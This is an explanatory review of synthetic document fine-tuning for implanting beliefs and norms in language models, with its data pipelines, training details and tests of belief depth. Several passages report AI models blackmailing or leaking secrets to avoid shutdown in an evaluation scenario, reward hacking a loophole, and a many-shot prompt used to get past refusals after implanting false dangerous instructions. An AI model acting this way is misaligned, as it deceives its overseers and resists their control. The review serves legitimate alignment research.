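# Synthetic document fine-tuning before supervision: teaching a model norms and beliefs by describing them

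## Describing a norm before demonstrating it

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a language model on generated texts that describe a fact, a norm or a character as if it were real. The texts resemble ordinary writing, such as articles, memos, podcast transcripts and short stories. The model learns from them by predicting each next word, as it did with web pages earlier in its training, and does not practise acting on their content in conversation. Seeding is the use of SDF before supervision. The model first trains on descriptions of a norm, then receives the examples, ratings or rewards that teach it to act on that norm.

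### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's weights, and its stages differ mainly in their data and the signal the data provide. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it released the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

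Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, with code and scientific papers. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}), so the model is trained to predict every token. The text has no labels marking good or bad conduct.

Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) places it between general pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and lists its usual ingredients: filtered web pages, code and mathematics, question-and-answer text, and synthetic textbooks. Developers typically lower the learning rate at this stage so that each update is smaller. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. Its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, deliberately included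 some instruction data and reasoning traces in the midtraining mix, so the boundary with later stages is blurred in practice. SDF uses plain documents and the same objective, so it fits naturally at this stage.

Post-training is all training after the document stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict good replies already written for a set of conversations. SFT is called alignment fine-tuning when those conversations demonstrate the conduct a developer wants. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a test suite, trained reward model or other procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

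For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the document stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. A model therefore starts post-training with many expectations already formed, including some about how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" to mean the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (one that has had only the document stages) draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. Seeding is an attempt to shift that prior before post-training begins.

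### One norm in three forms

Agents are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. One norm for them is that an agent that cannot complete a task says so and does not fake the result. For example, if a user asks an agent to run a company's software tests and the test server is down, the agent can report the failure, as the norm requires, or it can make up a table in which every test passes.

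A developer can put the norm into training data as a description. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at Anthropic, found that the most effective documents either imitated pretraining text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed Anthropic's norms in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. An invented piece from an accountants' newsletter could run like this:

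> The reconciliation agent could not open two of our nine ledgers last quarter. In its report, it named both, left their totals blank and included the error message. Our controller complained about the delay, but admitted that a plausible made-up number would have set her back a week. The developer gives much the same reason in its published norms. People act on what an agent gives them, so an invented figure does damage that leaving a gap would not.

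The passage describes the conduct and a reason for it, and includes a bystander who is not entirely pleased. It has no prompt and no reply for the model to imitate.

The same norm can be demonstrated with a transcript. The user asks for a test run, the tool returns a connection error, and the assistant says it could not run the tests, reports the error and offers to try again. Fine-tuning on the transcript makes that reply more likely after that prompt. A label contains even less of the norm, because it records which reply was better but not why. For example, an annotator might compare the admission of failure with a reply that invents a table of passing tests, and mark the admission as better. In RL, a grader might give the admission a 1 and the invented table a 0.

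### Why examples leave the rule open

The demonstration with the dead server fits three rules equally well: "report honestly what you did and did not do", "mention connection errors", and "admit failure when the log would expose a false claim". More transcripts with dead servers would not distinguish these rules, because all three prescribe the same reply. The rules can differ when an agent has to summarize forty interviews and can open only thirty. If it sees no error message and no reader will check, only the first rule requires it to disclose that it did not read ten of them. Developers cannot list every such case in advance, so their labels underspecify the behaviour they want.

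In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a deliberately small experiment using chat transcripts that expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote two model specs, one for each of the two broader values. A model spec, or constitution, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. They trained one copy of a base model on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts. Each copy generalized its preferences beyond cheese in the direction of its own spec.

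Less artificial data can also be underspecified. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant facing an unethical shortcut and never taking it, in scenarios built to resemble their tests. The rate of harmful acts on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its values, the best version of the data brought the rate down to about 3%. The assistant acted correctly in both sets of transcripts, so the extra gain came from something else in the replies, most likely the stated reasons, though the replies may also have been better in other ways.

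The seeding hypothesis follows from this. If many rules fit the labels, then describing the intended rule beforehand should make it the one that the model picks up from them. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why:

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(labels | rule) × P(rule)

When two rules explain the labels equally well, the first factor on the right is the same for both, so the choice depends on P(rule), the weight each rule had before the labels arrived. The documents are meant to raise that weight for the intended rule. The formula is only an aid to thought, since gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but it implies that seeding should matter most when the labels give the least evidence for one rule over another.

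The hypothesis also depends on the model being able to do out-of-context reasoning, which means acting on information it learned in training that the prompt does not mention. For example, the user with the broken test server will not quote the newsletter. A model that could only recite the norm when asked would gain little from seeding.

### Salience, sparse labels and weak labels

A pretrained model already has some concept of honest reporting, as well as concepts of flattery and covering one's tracks. A concept's salience is how readily the model uses it when several concepts would fit the training data. Seeding can work by adding content the model lacked, such as the details of a particular developer's spec, or by making a familiar concept more salient. Researchers often cannot distinguish these two effects experimentally.

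How much the documents have to teach depends on what is wrong with the labels. Sparse labels are correct but cover few examples or few kinds of situation, so even a large dataset can be sparse. Tice and colleagues used post-training data in which 150,000 of 2.15 million conversations were safety examples, but these dealt largely with misuse such as toxic content, while the researchers tested for deception, power-seeking and the like. Anthropic's training had a similar gap at the time of Claude 4. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, and they think this largely explains why the models misbehaved as agents.

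Weak labels come from a source less capable than the model, and some of them are therefore wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this precise by having small models supervise large ones. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, collected its predictions on fresh examples, and trained a stronger model on those predictions, mistakes included. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

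PGR = (strong model on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model on correct labels − weak supervisor)

A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the errors did not reduce its performance. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered much less when predicting which chat answers people prefer.

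Weak labels pose a harder problem for seeding than sparse ones. A grader that cannot rerun the software tests will approve the invented table whenever it looks convincing. These mistakes are systematic, so the labels fit "produce what the grader will accept" better than "report honestly". In terms of Bayes' rule, the labels are now evidence against the intended rule, and a description given beforehand has to outweigh them rather than just break a tie, as it did with sparse labels. Enough faulty labels should outweigh any given amount of seeding. Burns and colleagues add that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, which would make a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than the supervisors' errors in their experiments.

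Burns and colleagues also ran an early test of whether making a task more salient to the strong model helps it learn from weak labels. Before training it on weak judgements of chat answers, they fine-tuned it on the conversations and candidate answers as plain text, ignoring which answers people had ranked higher. This improved the PGR by approximately 10–20%, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra step. Some of the answers came from humans or stronger models, so the text may have leaked a little information about quality. The text contained only examples from the task, with no description of what makes an answer good. The experiment therefore supports the idea that unlabelled text can change what a model learns from labels, but leaves open whether describing a rule has the same effect. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience among the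 unsolved problems.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Several experiments on seeding use the same test, which Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays an email agent at a fictional company. While reading the messages, it learns that it may be shut down or replaced and finds a way to prevent this, such as evidence of an affair involving the employee in charge of the shutdown. The score is the share of runs in which the model takes a harmful action, such as blackmail or leaking company secrets. In other variants, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The test is useful for studying generalization because it looks nothing like the short conversations used in most alignment fine-tuning. The scenario is also plainly theatrical, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fall back on what they learned about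 AI from fiction. They ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before the test became public, so those models could not have learned about it from the web.

### From invented chatbots to production models

Two papers from the autumn of 2023 laid the groundwork. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked each model to reply as one of the chatbots, giving it the chatbot's name and a question in English but not the chatbot's task. When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, GPT-3 performed the task in at most 6% of cases, which the researchers regard as noise, since it scored 2% without this training. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, the figure rose to 17%. Recalling the descriptions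 was far easier than acting on them, and even the smallest models learned to state what a chatbot does.

Another experiment in the same paper is close to seeding in miniature. Berglund and colleagues trained a smaller model by RL to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and the second term pays out only for a reply in German. Control models, whose earlier documents had left out Pangolin, learned to write cheerful English reviews and never found the bonus. Models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions were replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, for almost ten times the reward. The reward function was identical, and the earlier documents determined what the models learned from it. Here they led to a loophole, a reminder that the mechanism works for bad lessons as well as good ones.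 After RL the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so the habit had come loose from the description that started it.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an earlier training stage can change how much a model absorbs from a later one. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on questions about them, together with definitions that linked each alias to a person. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked those that did not. In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The effect was small and became noticeable only in models of about a billion parameters or more. On one test, definitions with a tag the model had never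 seen did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. The order also differs from seeding, because the answers came early and affected how much the model learned from later documents.

In 2025 researchers moved from single sentences to large sets of realistic documents. They used these documents to implant invented facts, which raised the question of belief depth (how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge). They also tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a scoring procedure, would cause it to reward hack.

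In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues stated that Anthropic had applied its new techniques, including SDF on documents about Claude's constitution, to every production model starting with Claude Opus 4.5, and had seen improvements. Those models also received better demonstrations and more varied RL environments, so their results don't show how much the documents contributed. The controlled comparisons come mainly from Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models, the smaller tiers of the Claude family, and Anthropic reports no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

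## How the documents are written and trained on

To teach a model the norm about honest failure, a developer needs thousands of varied but consistent documents like the accountants' newsletter, which language models write. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, published the recipe that most later work follows. A model breaks one master text down into claims, document types and ideas, then drafts and rewrites the documents.

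### The master text

The master text, which Wang and colleagues call a universe context, describes in detail a world in which the claim they want to teach is true. Many of their test claims were false, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single sentence is not enough because documents written separately would fill in its consequences differently. If the claim were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, one document might change the length of Earth's year while another described a mechanism that preserved it. The master text has to settle such questions beforehand.

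The master text for a norm is usually a model spec or constitution. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind used documents and then chat data to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of good traits. The team began with a short bulleted list of the traits, but the text that worked best also explained how to weigh them against one another and when not to act on them. The team did not test this difference in isolation, but it gives a plausible explanation. A generator given only a list forces a trait into every scene. If most documents have the form "in situation X, the model shows trait Y", the trained model can lower its loss by learning to always show Y.

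The master text for honest reporting would therefore need to state both the norm and its limits. The norm is that an agent reports the work it could not do and explains why. The agent need not mention a connection that dropped for a second and recovered, and it can report that a password failed without printing the password. The text would also give the newsletter's reason for the norm and describe offices that have learned to plan for incomplete reports.

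Developers differ in how much they invent about the world the documents describe. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, wanted a model to believe that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. Their master text, written with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, describes a future in which the industry has adopted this view, and the documents cite an imaginary monograph and made-up safety statistics. Kutasov and colleagues forbid nearly all such detail in their prompts. Their documents may include no facts about the world beyond what the constitution contains, and no dates, links or experts with credentials, because the model might learn the invented details and later hallucinate. This was easier for them because Anthropic's constitution exists, so most of what a document says about it can be true, while documents that teach a false belief have to invent evidence for it.

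### From claims to drafts

In Wang and colleagues' method, a model extracts key facts from the master text. For each fact, it lists the types of document in which the fact might naturally appear online, expands each type into more specific ideas, and writes several documents for each idea. In a complete example printed by Jose and Stastny, the starting fact is that AI models that exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences. The document type is a science museum label, and the idea is a label for general visitors in a wing on the history of AI safety. The label compares the models to someone who sits on a couch and shakes a fitness tracker to collect steps. Jose and Stastny used a larger model for the ideas and a cheaper one for the writing, and filtered for variety at both planning stages.

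The text on honest reporting might include the claim that an agent that cannot read all its sources lists the ones it missed. That claim could appear in a newsletter, a complaint to a software vendor or a discussion forum. The forum document might be a thread in which a graduate student asks whether anyone trusts agents to summarize interviews.

Kutasov and colleagues expand their plan on a larger scale. Claude proposes about a hundred document types and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then writes several documents of one subtype within a single context window, which makes them more likely to differ. The researchers tell Claude to include some critical and neutral documents and not to use names it overuses, including Chen, Johnson, Sarah and Emily. For their first experiment with fiction, they used a simpler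 method, giving a base model the constitution, a title and a word count and having it continue the text as a story.

Google DeepMind's team adds a plan for each document, which sets the "what, how and why" before drafting begins. The "what" is the trait, and the "how" is the action that shows it. The "why" covers both why the action shows the trait and how the reader learns this. Someone may quote the model's explanation, an observer may infer the reason, or the consequences may make it obvious.

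In the forum thread, the "what" is admitting incomplete work, and the "how" is a summary that opens by listing the ten recordings, out of forty, that failed to load. The "why" comes from the student, who says she had been about to write "all participants agreed" in her thesis and went back to listen to those ten. Without the "why", the thread would leave the rule as unclear as the transcript with the dead test server did.

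Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by holding the corpus at 40,000 documents and changing the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, the corpus was all paraphrases of the master text. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirectly related questions. This fits an earlier result by Wang and colleagues, who found that rewordings of the master text did about as well as documents on a test that presents the true and false accounts side by side. A norm has to apply in situations that no document describes, so the indirect questions are the better guide for seeding.

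### Critique, rewriting and filtering

First drafts can be vague, contradict the master text or contain unfilled placeholders for names. Wang and colleagues had a model criticize and rewrite every draft, and at first reported that this drastically increased belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the master text, so the rewriting had mostly repaired an avoidable fault. Rewriting still helped after they fixed the bug, but less.

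Slocum and colleagues had Claude revise a set of poor drafts to improve one quality at a time. Making the drafts more consistent with the master text helped substantially, as did stating the claim more plainly. Making them more realistic helped much less. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. One round of revision improved an ordinary corpus, but a second had no effect or made it slightly worse.

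Kutasov and colleagues give each draft and the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which lists the draft's problems and writes a better version. A later step scores the rewrites and drops any that are inconsistent with the constitution. They measured the effect of rewriting on chat data, not on documents. When they left out the final rewrite of replies in conversations where the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma, the rate of harmful acts on the agentic misalignment tests rose from about 1% to 19%. Google DeepMind's team recommends saving the most expensive model for critique and rewriting. In its experience, criticizing even a bad draft and rewriting it from scratch can give a better result than a single attempt by the same model.

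Google DeepMind's team also bans certain patterns. In a "conversion arc," a character is frustrated with the AI and then has an epiphany about its true intentions. "Propaganda" is generic corporate praise with nothing concrete behind it. The team suspects that conversion arcs give a muddled training signal, which is plausible because the model learns to predict the character's accusation as well as the change of heart. With these bans, the team puts more weight on realism than the results of Slocum and colleagues seem to justify. However, Slocum and colleagues tested belief in facts, and tone may matter more when the subject is a character. The team did not test the bans separately.

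The newsletter passage in the previous section comes close to a conversion arc, since the controller complains and then concedes the point. A rewrite could keep the opening, where the agent reports the two ledgers it could not open, but leave her annoyed:

> Our controller had wanted to close the books by Friday and was not pleased. IT restored access on Monday, and one of the ledgers contained a refund that nobody had expected.

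The refund now makes the reason clear without a character having to state it. Any figure the agent had invented for that ledger would almost certainly have been wrong.

Filtering and deduplication come last. Google DeepMind's team uses a model to reject unrealistic or otherwise poor items. It then removes items whose embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, are too close to those of other items. The team gives these details for its chat data but says it built its documents in a similar way. If two forum threads about missing recordings differed only in the student's subject, the team would remove one. It also scans whole batches for patterns that are harmless in one document but far too common across the corpus.

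### Which tokens count towards the loss

With the addition of a mask, the pretraining loss covers training on both documents and conversations:

L = − Σ m_t log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1})

The mask m_t is 1 if the token x_t counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise. For a document, m_t is 1 for every token, so the model trained on the newsletter has to predict the blank totals, the controller's displeasure and the unexpected refund. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, m_t is 1 only in the assistant's turns. The model still uses the user's request and the tool's error message as context, but it is not trained to predict them.

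The loss mask affects how well training implants a fact. Slocum and colleagues put false facts into invented conversations, such as one where a user asks about baking a cake and the assistant recommends 450°F. The conversations implanted the facts less well than documents did when the loss covered only the assistant's turns, but equally well when it also covered the user's. Part of the advantage of documents therefore seems to come from training on all the text, including the parts that a chat format would assign to the user.

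Kutasov and colleagues got less even results when they converted their documents about the constitution into questions and answers. The original documents taught the constitution's contents better than the converted ones, but were only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model trained on such chats could learn the information, but also learn that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this topic. If they masked the user's turns, as is usual, that could also explain some of the gap.

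### Low-rank adapters

Updating all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Many SDF experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, so A and B together have far fewer entries than W. If W is square with 8,192 rows and r is 64, they have about 1 million entries, compared with 67 million in W. The constant α scales the correction. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 64, an α of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00001 for open models, and Jose and Stastny later used the same rank and learning rate.

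A LoRA adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can make to the model, but even a very low rank can be enough to implant a belief. Slocum and colleagues found that rank 1 did much worse than rank 64 after one pass through 40,000 documents, but performed strongly after ten. However, Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, implanted wildly false facts better than LoRA did. Experiments with adapters may therefore understate how much the same documents could change a model in a developer's full training run.

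### Ordinary text and the document tag

A model trained only on documents about one subject starts to mention that subject when asked about other things. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false history of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for a fatal nerve disease. When they asked how the US regulator evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model gave Relyvrio as an example. Every training document was about the drug, so the model could lower its loss by becoming more likely to mention it in any context. A model trained only on the honest-reporting corpus might likewise mention unopened ledgers when asked to plan a holiday.

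One remedy is to mix in ordinary pretraining text. Slocum and colleagues added one web page for every synthetic document, making 80,000 items in total. They also put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document and set m_t to 0 for the tag, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. Because the tag appears before every synthetic document but never before a web page, the model can learn to raise the subject only when the tag is present. Users don't type the tag, so the habit mostly doesn't appear in conversation.

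The knowledge remained active, although it might have been expected to stay dormant too. Combining the tag with web text cut unwanted mentions more than web text alone did, with little effect on belief. Counting the tag towards the loss lowered belief, and removing the web text increased unwanted mentions. Another option was to hide larger parts of each document from the loss, such as its first third, but some of these stronger versions weakened belief.

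The tag is less clearly desirable for seeding. It is meant to stop a model from volunteering a fact, whereas a seeded norm should affect how the model learns from later examples without being prompted. Slocum and colleagues measured only mentions and beliefs, so their results don't show whether the tag also weakens a norm's influence on later training.

The share of ordinary text also varies. Jose and Stastny normally mixed synthetic documents and web text in equal parts, but also tried mixtures with 90% and 99% web text. They kept the total at roughly 113,000 to 150,000 documents, so raising the share of web text also reduced the number of synthetic documents, to only about 1,500 in the 99% mixture.

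### Where the documents go in

The documents can be introduced as early as pretraining. Tice and colleagues mixed theirs into the pretraining corpus, so the model was trained on the descriptions while it was still acquiring most of its knowledge. Revising the documents is expensive because each new version requires another pretraining run.

Midtraining lets many experiments start from the same pretrained model, which avoids repeating pretraining for each one. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents and then on a small, general set of chat transcripts, which taught it to hold a conversation without targeting any specific behavior. In their experiment with stories, the comparison model received the same chat training but no documents, so any difference between the two models came from the stories.

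The third option is to start from a model that has already been through post-training. This is convenient because researchers can question the model as soon as document training ends. Slocum and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Jose and Stastny also started from a post-trained model, although they call their document stage midtraining. However, training on plain documents can damage the model's existing chat skills. Google DeepMind's team saw severe losses of capability during weeks of failed attempts, and believes that switching to a pretrained starting point helped.

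Starting from a chat model also limits what an experiment can show about seeding, because the model has already interpreted and learned from demonstrations and preference labels. The documents can only affect what it learns from later training, such as the RL that Jose and Stastny ran next. An experiment on a base model is closer to the intended use.

### How much text

Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to believe a single false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens in all. Less plausible facts needed more. They usually used 40,000 documents, which cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Repeating a smaller corpus also worked for plausible facts. For one highly implausible fact, however, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 lowered the rate of belief on open-ended questions from 80%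 to 50%.

Experiments on norms and character have used from a similar amount to several hundred times more. The table gives the amount of synthetic text, excluding any web text mixed in with it. It includes work by Korbak and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, who tested midtraining on documents about aligned AI.

| Experiment | Synthetic text | Model and training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, stories only | 14M tokens | Claude base model, before general chat training |
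| Slocum and colleagues, one false fact | 40,000 documents, 20M tokens | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, after post-training |
| Li and colleagues, model spec midtraining | 41M tokens | Pretrained model, before alignment fine-tuning |
| Jose and Stastny, reward hacking as acceptable | About 56,000 documents, 200M tokens | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, after post-training and before further RL |
| Kutasov and colleagues, constitution and stories | Over 300M tokens | Claude base model, before general chat training |
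| Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI | 230,000 documents, 340M tokens | Pretrained model, before reasoning post-training |
| Tice and colleagues | About 11B tokens | 6.9-billion-parameter model, during pretraining |

The number of documents is a poor measure of how much text a model is trained on, because document lengths vary widely. Jose and Stastny's documents average about 3,600 tokens, roughly seven times the length of those by Slocum and colleagues, while OpenAI's average about 1,500. Token totals can also mislead, because a constitution contains many norms and a false fact is only one claim. If 300 million tokens were divided evenly among fifteen principles, each would get 20 million, the amount Slocum and colleagues used to teach a false baking temperature for cakes.

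## How deeply the described beliefs take hold

After training a model on thousands of documents about honest reporting, a developer needs to know whether it applies the norm wherever it is relevant or only repeats the documents when a question resembles them. Nobody can look up a belief in a model's weights, so researchers define belief by what the model does. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

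Slocum and colleagues built on this definition to measure belief depth. They checked whether the model uses the claim in related problems, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity on the claim resembles its activity on genuine knowledge.

The researchers applied these tests to 24 false claims, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that asserted the claim as convincingly as possible, and kept the one that worked best. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that a subject such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" leads to a new answer, 450°F instead of 350°F.

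### Use in related problems

A model that really believed 450°F was the right temperature would use that figure without anyone mentioning it. Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, advice on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The estimate depends on the claim only indirectly, because temperature affects how long an oven lasts, which affects the budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

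Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, but worse when the claim was egregiously false. The result is more notable for SDF, because a request for oven software looks nothing like the documents. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

Mechanistic editing mostly failed. In one of the claims, an invented economist discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked whether a finance degree should require courses in psychology, the SDF model recommended them and cited the discovery, while the edited model gave arguments for both sides without mentioning it. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so the researchers had to cut the master text into pieces. A short piece such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" gave the model too little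 context to connect it with the others, while a longer one made the link between subject and answer less clear. Making more edits did not reliably help.

A model can also score high here without believing the claim if it brings up its implanted subject too often, as with the drug Relyvrio, because it will seem to be applying the claim widely. The document tag and the added web text reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

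### Challenge and self-scrutiny

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the beliefs. In one test, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find the errors in a passage that supported the false claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to get the model to abandon the false claim.

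Prompted models often gave up the claim, but SDF models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. Telling an SDF model about its training lowered its belief in the claim only slightly. In the debates, SDF models often defended the claim with details from the master text.

When Wang and colleagues put the true account in a trained model's system prompt, the model reversed its choices on multiple-choice questions that set the true answer against the false one, but its free-form answers changed much less. Further training on unrelated mathematics did not weaken the beliefs. Separately, they taught a model false instructions on four dangerous topics, including how to make ricin, and then used a prompt with 400 examples to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false instructions instead of the accurate ones it had learned in pretraining.

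Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in implanted false claims. They implanted six such claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They told it to think critically and look for contradictions, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. The model changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

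The researchers note that current reasoning training may simply not reward a model for questioning what it already believes. A model trained to check its own knowledge could do better. These experiments also gave the model no outside evidence, whereas an agent working for weeks with web access would keep finding recipes that call for 350°F. Wang and colleagues say they had not properly tested this kind of extended use.

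### What a linear probe measures

Behaviour alone might not show whether a model believes a claim or only acts as if it did, so researchers also look inside. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses only those numbers. To build one for truth, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations h, usually at the last token, in one chosen layer. They then find a list of weights w and a constant b for the score

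s = w · h + b

so that s is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score shows how far a statement lies along it. The model's own weights stay fixed, so the probe can only pick up a distinction that the activations already contain.

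The simplest choice of direction, which Wang and colleagues used, is the difference between two averages:

w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

They computed it for Claude 3.5 Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. To check that the probe had not just learned something about Spanish, they tested it on simple statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger. Its accuracy on these averaged 95%. Slocum and colleagues instead fitted w and b by logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability that the statement is true and adjusts the weights to match the known answers.

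Slocum and colleagues tested implanted beliefs with a truth probe. For example, they turned a multiple-choice question about baking cakes into two statements, one giving 450°F and the other 350°F, and counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the first as true and the second as false. By this measure, SDF did well on most claims outside the egregious group. Prompting also did well, even though prompted models often dropped the same claims when challenged. An ordinary probe can evidently classify a statement as true merely because the model is following its instructions.

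To make the test harder, Slocum and colleagues trained an adversarial probe on implanted claims as well as ordinary ones. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could succeed by detecting anything that came from synthetic documents. The probe still identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the point where its pretraining data end) and three of the five about events shortly before it.

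A probe can separate two groups of claims even if the model believes both. The researchers found that the adversarial probe relied on features related to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than web text does, so the probe may have partly learned the generator's writing style. The same quirk showed up in conversation, where models often stated the implanted belief when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. A corpus about honest reporting would have a similar quirk if its narrators always expressed astonishment when an agent admitted a failure.

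### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

How plausible a claim is before training strongly affects how well SDF implants it. The table compares the four groups that Slocum and colleagues used. The results under challenge come from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the probe results come from the smaller one.

| Type of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
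| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually kept | Missed all |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually kept | Detected |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Kept for some claims but not others | Detected |

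Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with 12 claims: four about events after the cutoff, four about events before it and four egregious falsehoods. On their strictest test, which sets the true and false accounts side by side, belief was strongest for the events after the cutoff, weaker for those before it and weakest for the egregious falsehoods. On easier questions, models often seemed to believe even the egregious falsehoods. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the correct inverse square law when shown both accounts side by side.

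There are two reasons to be cautious about the high scores for recent events. The researchers chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so an untrained model often assigned the false version a higher probability than the true one. The reported scores also cover only the questions each model answered, and on open-ended questions about events near or after the cutoff, the untrained model declined to answer about half the time and the trained one about a fifth of the time.

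A developer can partly predict how hard a claim will be to implant. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a two-way question, and this explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a poorer predictor.

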